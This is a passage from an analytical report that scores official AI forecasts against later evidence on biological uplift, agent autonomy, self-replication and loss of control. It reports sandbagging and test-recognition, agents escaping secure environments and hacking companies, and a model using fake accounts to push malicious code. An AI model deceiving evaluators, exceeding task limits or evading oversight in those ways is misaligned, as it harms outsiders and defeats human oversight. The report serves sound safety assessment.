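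Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). AI seemed to help with some of the work, though. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

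So few novices finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The pooled estimate does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for the models and people tested. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold improvement on written tasks with models of about the same generation, so AI probably did help more with written work than with physical work.

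The trial also helps to separate the barriers named in Annex B. All the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so components and equipment were no obstacle. Most still failed, which suggests that skill was a serious barrier by itself. But more than half of the internet group completed the cell culture task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some of the other failures had little to do with practical skill. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could remove that problem even if participants' laboratory skills stayed the same.

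More worryingly, the UK AI Security Institute reported from its internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help (a wet lab handles liquids, cells and chemicals). Participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may also have been more diligent, so this does not show that the model caused their success. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell culture task and did not find it. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

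Most experts had expected AI to make more difference. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer with 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to double the success rate. British officials had no access to this trial in 2023, but their emphasis on tacit knowledge compares well with the virologists' forecasts.

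### The safeguards that companies added

AI companies have behaved as if the risk were more serious than the laboratory trial suggests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections against helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it called a precaution. A month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach its "High" level of biological risk (Fortune, 2025). BGR quotes OpenAI's definition of that level as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" in creating biological or chemical threats.

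By 2026 the companies were making stronger statements. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for helping with new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached a similar verdict on Mythos 5.1, which it thought could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, rather than the more serious level above it.

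Some of the evidence behind such judgements is public. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the safety document for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, gives average scores from a virology uplift trial, which ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview in its most autonomous form. The model helped substantially, but plans written with it still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with an older model, Opus 4.6.

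A decision to add safeguards is weaker evidence of danger than a trial, because a company may add them when it cannot rule out a danger, without having shown that the danger exists. But it is some evidence, particularly when the safeguards annoy paying customers, since a company seeking only publicity could have found a way to get it without annoying them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company released Claude Fable 5, a filter blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company relaxed the filter, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests, but it still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

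Later evidence supports Annex B's remark that the effectiveness of safeguards varied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers until April 2026, 11 months after the company first deployed the filters. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Nothing suggests that any of them tried to make a weapon, but a gap that large makes it unwise to credit the safeguards for the absence of attacks.

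### Viruses designed by AI

Within six months, new research cast doubt on the National Academies' statement that no tool could design a virus from scratch. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 were working viruses. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the models' training data.

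Whether this contradicts the committee depends on what "from scratch" means. The researchers used a small, well-studied bacteriophage as a template and gave the models extra training on its relatives, so a strict reader could call the result a redesign. The committee's comment about data looks weaker, because the genomes of those relatives were already public in March 2025. However, the committee was writing about epidemic-scale threats, and a virus that infects bacteria is not one. There is no public report of an AI-designed virus that infects people.

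The committee's own "if-then" rule is no easier to apply. About 5% of the designs worked, but the committee had not said what success rate would count as "predictably", so officials could reasonably say that the condition was met or that it was nowhere near met. The rule needed to specify a success rate and, preferably, which viruses count.

American officials have remained cautious about such designs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works, and that the designs may turn out not to be viable or dangerous. In the same month, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their customers and the sequences they order. This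 policy strengthens the sort of supply chain barrier that Annex B relied on.

### Why the outcome is so hard to establish

Hacking produces thousands of incidents a year, but no publicly known biological attack has depended on AI. This is very weak evidence either way, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a new trial in which AI increased novices' success fivefold. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of a decade without such an outbreak would be about 97% at the lower risk and 93% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly help to show which risk was correct.

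Suspicious behaviour is easier to find but difficult to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. KEYT reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of use, and described five cases in which users had evaded its controls. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether they intended any harm. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on a mosquito-borne virus, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Such a request might come from a weapons programme or an ordinary university, so classifying it in an incident database would be partly a guess.

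Secrecy makes the assessments even harder to check. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their countries and the biological agents, and the UK AI Security Institute does not publish the details of its most sensitive tests. Both have good reasons, since a precise account of how a model helped would be useful to an attacker. Governments presumably know more about hostile weapons programmes than they publish. Outsiders can therefore check official claims only against evidence chosen partly because it was safe to release.

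Even a perfectly open trial would have to use substitutes. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a harmless virus, supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks, some simplified. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, join the steps together and avoid getting caught. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, some training and skilled help. The trial was therefore easier than a real attack in some ways and possibly harder in others, and nobody has measured how large these differences are.

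### Too cautious, or right about the barriers?

One can read this record as evidence that officials were too cautious. Within about three months of the discussion paper, models were beating biologists with doctorates on difficult questions, and by 2025 they could help amateurs write workable protocols. On this reading, officials described a rapidly changing capability as it stood when they wrote, and their reassuring word "limited" was soon out of date. They could have said how much improvement they expected, or named a test and a date, as the NCSC partly did for hacking.

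The other reading is that officials concentrated on the right thing. Knowledge alone was never enough to make a weapon, and Annex B listed the obstacles that would remain. When researchers put novices in a laboratory with the best models of 2025, hardly any of the novices finished. Annex B also described digital risks as the most likely to materialise by 2025, and that year's AI-assisted extortion and espionage fit this judgement far better than one that put biological attacks first.

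Both readings can be correct, because they are about different claims. The evidence for the judgement on barriers is good up to the end of 2025 but much weaker for the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, and models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI has described an experiment with Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 improved an ordinary laboratory procedure over several rounds of real tests. This shows that a model can be useful in the laboratory when it works with skilled people.

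The biggest weakness in the reassuring evidence is therefore that the participants were novices, who are the easiest people to recruit. A terrorist group with one trained biologist, or a state with a laboratory of them, may gain more from the same model. Anthropic has a similar concern about well-resourced attackers. Annex B's passage on weapons covered violent non-state groups but not states.

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would do the most to settle the disagreement. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The new trial would have to be much larger than the old one, with roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with the same sort of one-sided test. Researchers would also need to include people with some training, and to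 say beforehand how large a difference would show that the physical barriers were no longer holding.

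## Checking what was said about autonomous AI and loss of control

British officials described the AI agents of October 2023 accurately but gave readers little indication of how soon those agents would improve. They made almost no forecasts about loss of control, but they explained what an AI system would need to escape human control. Later tests and incidents provide some evidence on each requirement.

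### What officials said in 2023

In the discussion paper, the UK government explained that developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that prompts it to write a plan and carry it out step by step, using tools such as a web browser. The best-known agent at the time was AutoGPT. Agents could look up specific information online and solve problems in the video game Minecraft. They struggled with most other tasks because they got stuck in loops, could not correct their own mistakes or failed at a crucial step.

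Officials nevertheless thought rapid progress was likely to continue for several years. They reasoned that it had several separate causes, including better algorithms, better hardware and more spending, so a problem with one would probably not stop it. They expected that developers would need new approaches to keep increasing computing power and data at the same rate after 2030.

The officials were more cautious about human-level AI. They wrote that several leading companies believed they might build it within the decade, but that many researchers, and perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years. Because this describes opinion, we can check it against surveys from the time. The surveys that GO-Science cited in the UK government's Annex A gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Most of that range is more than twenty years after 2023, so the officials' description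 seems fair. The researchers' own forecast can't be confirmed until 2043, though it could be proved wrong sooner.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. This would be a narrower milestone than matching people at everything, so even if they are right, the twenty-year question would remain open for a while.

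The discussion paper described two routes to loss of control. People might hand important decisions to AI systems and find it hard to take them back, or AI systems might act to reduce human control. The second route would require an AI system with both the disposition to try and the capabilities to succeed despite countermeasures. Officials listed manipulating people, hacking and self-replication among the capabilities that would help. They wrote that no existing system could persist, replicate and adapt by itself online, though agents could already do some of the relevant tasks.

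GO-Science listed six abilities that future systems would need to be more generally capable: better memory, better planning and reasoning, better accuracy, more autonomy, a better understanding of the physical world and some capacity to improve themselves after release. It added that models might learn to tell whether they were being tested or in real use. It gave almost no dates. The main exception was its statement that people expected systems with "enhanced planning and memory capabilities" before 2024. It gave no measure of "enhanced", so a slightly longer limit on prompts would have confirmed the forecast.

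| Document | Statement | Official term | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | Agents get stuck in loops and fail at most tasks | None; describes the present | Accurate, but soon out of date |
| Discussion paper | Rapid progress continues for several years | Likely | True so far |
| Discussion paper | Many researchers do not expect human-level AI within twenty years | None; reports opinion | Fair description |
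| Discussion paper | No system can replicate and persist by itself | None; describes the present | Accurate when written |
| Annex A | Frontier models become more capable over the next few years | Almost certain | True |
| Annex A | Models learn to tell testing from real use | None; "could" | Happened, but too vague to score |

### How long a task models can finish

GO-Science noted in 2023 that there were no agreed measures of the riskiest abilities. The most widely used measure of autonomy since then is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

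P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is how long a skilled person takes to do the task, H is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against some common misreadings. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on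 the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in those 20 months implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the two doubling times need not agree exactly.

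If METR's time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026, and would not have reached 27 hours until around the end of 2027. Projecting METR's first trend forward therefore gave an underestimate, as did projecting AISI's doubling times for hacking. The officials who expected rapid progress to continue were right, and if anything progress sped up.

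GO-Science wrote that agents capable of more than basic tasks would require "substantial research", but its description of agents quickly became outdated. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the UK AI Security Institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure was over 40%. GO-Science's statement may well have been true, but ministers could not have known from it that the research would take less than two years.

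The same evidence helps to assess most of GO-Science's six abilities. Planning and autonomy have clearly improved. Memory presumably has too, because a model that kept losing track of what it had done could hardly finish a task that takes a person three working days. Accuracy is harder to judge, since a 50% time horizon allows for many failures. METR's tasks provide almost no evidence about understanding of the physical world. Self-improvement after release is the least certain of the six. AI now helps companies develop new models, but that isn't the same as a released model improving itself.

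### How far to trust the 27 hours

A model's estimated time horizon depends a lot on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

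The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to better people, which could affect the doubling time too.

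*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, tasks got steadily harder as they got longer. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth on METR's chart less impressive than it looked, but not the recent growth, which has all been above 30 minutes.

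These numbers are hard to predict, even for someone who follows them closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's November figure is far closer to the original 24. It is based on different tasks, so the comparison is not conclusive, but Cotra may have been right the first time and then overcorrected, and officials who have just underestimated AI could easily do the same.

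A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most real work because they are self-contained and a computer can usually mark them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from models' general benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was mostly criticising extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

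METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

It is safe to conclude that agents have improved enormously since 2023 and are still improving fast. But it would be unwise to settle a claim such as "AI can do three days of a professional's work" with the 27-hour figure alone. A resolution rule for that claim should specify the kind of work, how reliable the model must be and who judges the result.

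### Copying themselves

Later tests can show how long the discussion paper's statement about replication stayed true. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measures the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet: getting hold of a model's weights, getting computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of these tests, the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by the summer of 2025.

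A model's success rate on each separate skill overstates its chance of completing the whole chain. If it had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The true figure for 2025 models was probably lower, because they did worst at the last two stages, the tests were simplified, and a real copy would also have to avoid detection. But a model that could keep trying unnoticed would be more likely to succeed eventually than in a single attempt.

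The institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of any trying to replicate unprompted. Its published results cover models released up to October 2025. Models have since taken control of a well-defended test network, which requires some of the same skills, so we can't safely assume that they still struggle with the later stages. Officials would need newer tests to repeat the 2023 statement today.

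### Models that recognise tests

GO-Science's remark that models could tell testing from real use has proved one of the most perceptive in the annex, though the word "could" makes it impossible to score as right or wrong. If models behave better when they know they are being tested, they will look safer than they are. GO-Science recognised this, and listed the ability to detect testing among those that could make catastrophic outcomes more likely.

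By 2025 there was some evidence that models could behave differently when tested. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. It found no model that openly reasoned about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models identified that they were being tested and acted differently. Models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The institute acknowledged that models might also be sandbagging unprompted in ways its monitors could not detect.

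Sandbagging would make measurements such as time horizons understate what models can do. The problem is worse for tests of disposition, because a model can spoil them just by behaving well during the test, without hiding any ability.

### When a test reached real people

In July 2026, models in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. In some of their reasoning, the models treated those people as part of the test.

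Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found that a model had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of them. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic said nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The code did not get into the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

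AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking, and it acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. An ordinary customer would not have had the same setup. But the test reached outsiders because nobody stopped it, which was also a failure of human oversight. The discussion paper paid more attention to what AI systems might do than to mistakes by the people testing them. Such mistakes also led to models breaking into real organisations' systems in other tests in 2026.

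The incident matters most as evidence about disposition. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. This belief can be at most part of the explanation, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks either.

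Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat behaviour like the model's in the replays as important evidence, even though the targets there really were simulated. A sceptic could say that the model had correctly spotted a test and that its behaviour proves little, but the recommendation seems right because the model had reasoned in the same way during the original incident, when the people were real. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

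Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

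The discussion paper said that an AI system could become disposed to reduce human control if someone instructed it to, or if it had unintended goals that more influence would help it achieve. Mythos 5 fits neither case well. Its testers had set it a task, and it disregarded the limits of that task in order to complete it. Nothing suggests that it was seeking influence for itself or trying to escape. The incident shows a willingness to deceive people and ignore restrictions, which would be dangerous in a system that did have such goals, but it is not an example of the loss of control that officials had in mind.

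There is stronger evidence about what models can do than about what they are disposed to do. Models can work alone for much longer than they could in 2023, and they can break into defended networks. It is still unclear whether any of them is disposed to reduce human control, and this will probably become harder to find out as models get better at recognising tests.

### The five scenarios for 2030

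Each scenario describes how the world got to 2030, and parts of that description have dates. A checker can mark each dated part as on time, early, late or not yet due, but should not give the scenarios a Brier score, because they are not forecasts. In 2026 a checker may find that a scenario has already gone wrong, but cannot confirm a whole scenario before 2030.

| Scenario | What happens | Timing | Record to December 2026 |
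|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers build highly capable autonomous agents, which cause accidents and serious attacks | Breakthrough in the late 2020s | Agents came early, and from large companies |
| 2. AI disrupts the workforce | Companies adapt models to narrow tasks and robots; unemployment causes a backlash | Competition over narrow systems from the mid-2020s | Poor match; leading models stayed general |
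| 3. AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, along with fraud and other misuse | Moderate improvement throughout the 2020s | Too little progress |
| 4. Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, and evaluators cannot be sure it is safe | Rapid progress in the mid-2020s; launch near 2030 | Closest match |
| 5. AI disappoints | AI still struggles with multi-step tasks, and investors lose interest | Little progress beyond 2023 during the 2020s | Already contradicted |

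The fourth scenario comes closest. In it, more computing power and technical breakthroughs bring rapid improvement in the mid-2020s, and large companies sell access to their best systems while keeping the weights private. Evaluators "aren't sure if results accurately reflect behaviour" because the system may recognise that it is being tested. GO-Science placed that problem near 2030, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was already dealing with it in 2025 and 2026. The main mismatch is that the scenario has open models far behind the leading ones, whereas AISI put the gap at four to eight months.

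Some details of the first scenario fit the events of 2026 better. Its agents devise their own strategies, and "primary objectives are prioritised over collateral damage", which fairly describes what Mythos 5 did in July. But GO-Science was wrong about who would build such agents. In its scenario, they come from open-source developers who combine several systems, while a chip shortage hampers progress at the large companies.

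The fifth scenario is the easiest to judge. In it, AI systems cannot reliably complete multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision, and only a few organisations use semi-autonomous agents even in 2030. Progress could still stall and investors could still lose interest, but AI has already gone well beyond what this scenario allows for the whole decade. It was still reasonable to include it in 2023, because the set of scenarios would have been too narrow without a disappointing one. At the time, agents were getting stuck in loops and nobody knew whether developers would run short of good training data.

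None of GO-Science's five scenarios gets the timing right. Highly capable autonomous agents appear in only two of them, and no earlier than the late 2020s. "Late 2020s" presumably means 2027 to 2029, so the error is one to three years. That is a small error for a technology forecast but a large one for a government, which might need most of that time to pass a law or build a testing centre. GO-Science also deliberately left out a benign scenario because it wanted to test policies against difficult conditions.

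GO-Science did better at identifying what would matter. Of the five uncertainties behind the scenarios, capability, ownership and safety have been central to events so far. But an official who used the scenarios in 2024 to decide when Britain should be ready for autonomous agents would probably have planned for about 2028.

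## Checking the International AI Safety Report, edition by edition

The International AI Safety Report contains few forecasts that anyone could score. It mostly describes the evidence available at the time, and later progress doesn't make such a description false. A checker can still measure how long each description remained safe to act on. The statements about misuse soon stopped meeting that standard, one of them in about four months. The central statement about loss of control has lasted more than two years, although events in the summer of 2026 weakened it.

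### How to follow a statement

The checker matches a sentence in one edition with its counterpart in the next. If the wording changed, the checker records whether the experts now thought AI more or less capable, and what evidence they gave for the change. The checker also finds the month in which models overtook the original sentence, which is the first month in which it would have been wrong if written then. Experts can revise a sentence long before or after that month, so the revision date and the overtaking date need separate columns.

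The January 2025 edition makes the first step fairly easy. Most chapters include a passage beginning "Since the publication of the Interim Report", which lists what Bengio and the other experts thought had changed since May 2024. But the lists are incomplete. In May 2024 the experts wrote that some experts considered loss of control a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. In January 2025 they changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in the same sentence. This upward revision is easy to miss because they did not point it out.

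Unchanged wording can also hide progress. In October 2023 the UK government said existing models had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments". The same words appear in the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and the January 2025 edition again described "some ability" to give troubleshooting guidance, this time for known weapons. Over those fifteen months, models went from limited use in a laboratory to beating experts on the UK AI Security Institute's troubleshooting questions. "Some ability" was accurate throughout, but a reader who compared only the summaries would have seen no progress.

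The table gives the wording in each edition. The panel released the second full edition on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and there has been no third.

| Edition | Biological and chemical help | Automated cyber attack | Autonomy and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | "Not yet any substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | "Broad consensus" that current AI "lacks the capabilities" |
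| January 2025 | "Some ability" to give instructions for known weapons | Capable of "low- and medium-complexity" tasks | The same consensus, with "modest further advancements" |
| October 2025 | "New challenges across biological risks" | New challenges for cyber security | Systems "operate autonomously for longer periods" |
| November 2025 | Attackers bypass safeguards "around half of the time" in ten attempts | The same | Layered safeguards strengthen protection against "misuse and malfunction" |
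| February 2026 | Companies could not rule out help to novices | AI cannot yet carry out attacks entirely by itself | Agents "reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour |

In July 2026 a United Nations panel published a preliminary assessment of AI. Bengio co-chairs that panel as well, but it has different members and covers a much wider range of subjects, including education, agriculture and child safety. A checker shouldn't treat the panel's assessment as another edition of the International AI Safety Report, because differences in wording might only reflect different authors.

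### Biological and chemical help

When the interim report was written, few studies had tested whether AI helped people find out how to cause biological harm, and the report called their results mixed. No study had tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work. The report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, for lack of scientific work. It added that future large-scale threats "have scarcely been assessed and are hard to rule out".

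The January 2025 edition was much more worrying, mainly because of o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. In OpenAI's tests, evaluators preferred o1's plans for reproducing known biological threats to plans by people with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4's. It correctly answered 80% of questions about releasing a biological weapon, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, which was released only four months earlier. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium", and the report cited that decision in its key findings.

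So the May 2024 statement held for about four months, if better plans count as evidence of help. A stricter reader could object that OpenAI had compared o1 with experts and had not tested whether it helped novices. The International AI Safety Report made the same objection in January, saying that the practical value for novices "remains uncertain".

For written and computer-based tasks, that second statement held for about six months. Trials found that models from around the middle of 2025 gave novices large benefits on these tasks. The statement still holds for laboratory work, where the largest trial found no significant benefit. The January experts had correctly pointed out that nobody had yet published such a trial.

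In 2024 the experts looked for evidence that models were dangerous and found little. By February 2026 they were reporting that companies had been unable to find enough evidence that models were safe and had added protections as a result.

### Automated cyber attack

According to the May 2024 edition, models could complete basic exercises and hack a "highly insecure website", but could not carry out attacks with many steps. The January 2025 edition reported much better results. In a competition run by American defence and health research agencies, teams used AI to find, exploit and fix flaws in real open-source software. On a test from that competition, o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. A Google system had also found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

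The experts also reported clear limits. On another set of hacking exercises, models without guidance solved no task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. They also wrote that published systems "have not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions". That statement is easier to check than the summary's "low- and medium-complexity", because it describes an event that either has happened or has not.

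It had happened by September 2025 only if the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected that month counts, which is debatable because people still directed the campaign. If it counts, the January statement held for eight months, and the vaguer May 2024 statement about sophisticated tasks held for about sixteen.

A stricter test is whether AI can carry out an attack with nobody directing it. In the second full edition, published in February 2026, the experts still thought it could not. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. The February statement therefore held for about five months, though it had looked doubtful since April,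 when a model first completed a full attack on one of the British government's test networks.

The January report also considered whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. It said AI would probably tip the balance towards attackers only if it automated tasks needed for attack but not the matching tasks in defence, or if attackers got advanced models that some defenders lacked. It gave hospitals as an example of such defenders, because their security budgets are small and their networks old. This forecast cannot be scored because it had no date or probability, but it was more useful to a minister than the report's other answer, that "the impact remains unclear", because it identified what to watch for.

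### Autonomy and loss of control

The wording on loss of control changed the least between editions. The 2024 interim report and the first full edition, in 2025, both described a "broad consensus" that the AI of the day was not capable enough to pose this risk. But they defined the risk differently. In 2024, loss of control meant that society could "no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems, even ones that were clearly causing harm. In 2025, it meant that one or more systems operated "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The later definition is narrower in that it excludes cases where there is a clear way to regain control, but broader in that a single system is enough.

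The January 2025 International AI Safety Report listed ten capabilities that might help AI undermine human control, including deception, persuasion, hacking and copying itself. OpenAI had run or commissioned tests of all ten on o1. One outside organisation concluded that the model had "the basic capabilities needed to do simple" scheming, meaning that it could pursue a goal by evading human oversight. The report called these abilities "rudimentary" and said, "Existing AI systems are not capable of undermining human control."

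The second of those statements has held up less well than the first. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio said that agents from leading companies had "escaped their individual containment to cheat on assigned tasks" and had tried to evade detection. He was speaking for himself and urging governments to act, so his account is less guarded than a text that a hundred experts had to agree on. Even so, agents that escape a secure environment and try to hide what they did are hard to describe as incapable of undermining control. If the statement stopped being true in July 2026, it had held for eighteen months.

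The broader consensus probably still holds, though narrowly. OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published an account of it, which suggests that the company had a way to regain control.

The second full edition describes autonomy in more measurable terms. According to the highlights reproduced in *AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, coding agents "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This was probably out of date within weeks, when METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours. "Reliably" implies a much higher success rate and therefore shorter tasks, but even if the model were reliable only on tasks a tenth as long, that would be more than an hour. At the bottom of METR's very wide confidence interval, though, a tenth would be only about half an hour.

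### How long the statements lasted

| Statement | Written | Overtaken by | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong evidence of biological help | May 2024 | o1, September 2024 | 4 |
| Value to novices uncertain | January 2025 | Models of mid-2025, for written work only | About 6 |
| No substantial evidence of automating sophisticated hacking | May 2024 | Espionage campaign, September 2025 | 16 |
| No autonomous intrusions into real systems | January 2025 | The same campaign, or the attack on Hugging Face | 8 or 18 |
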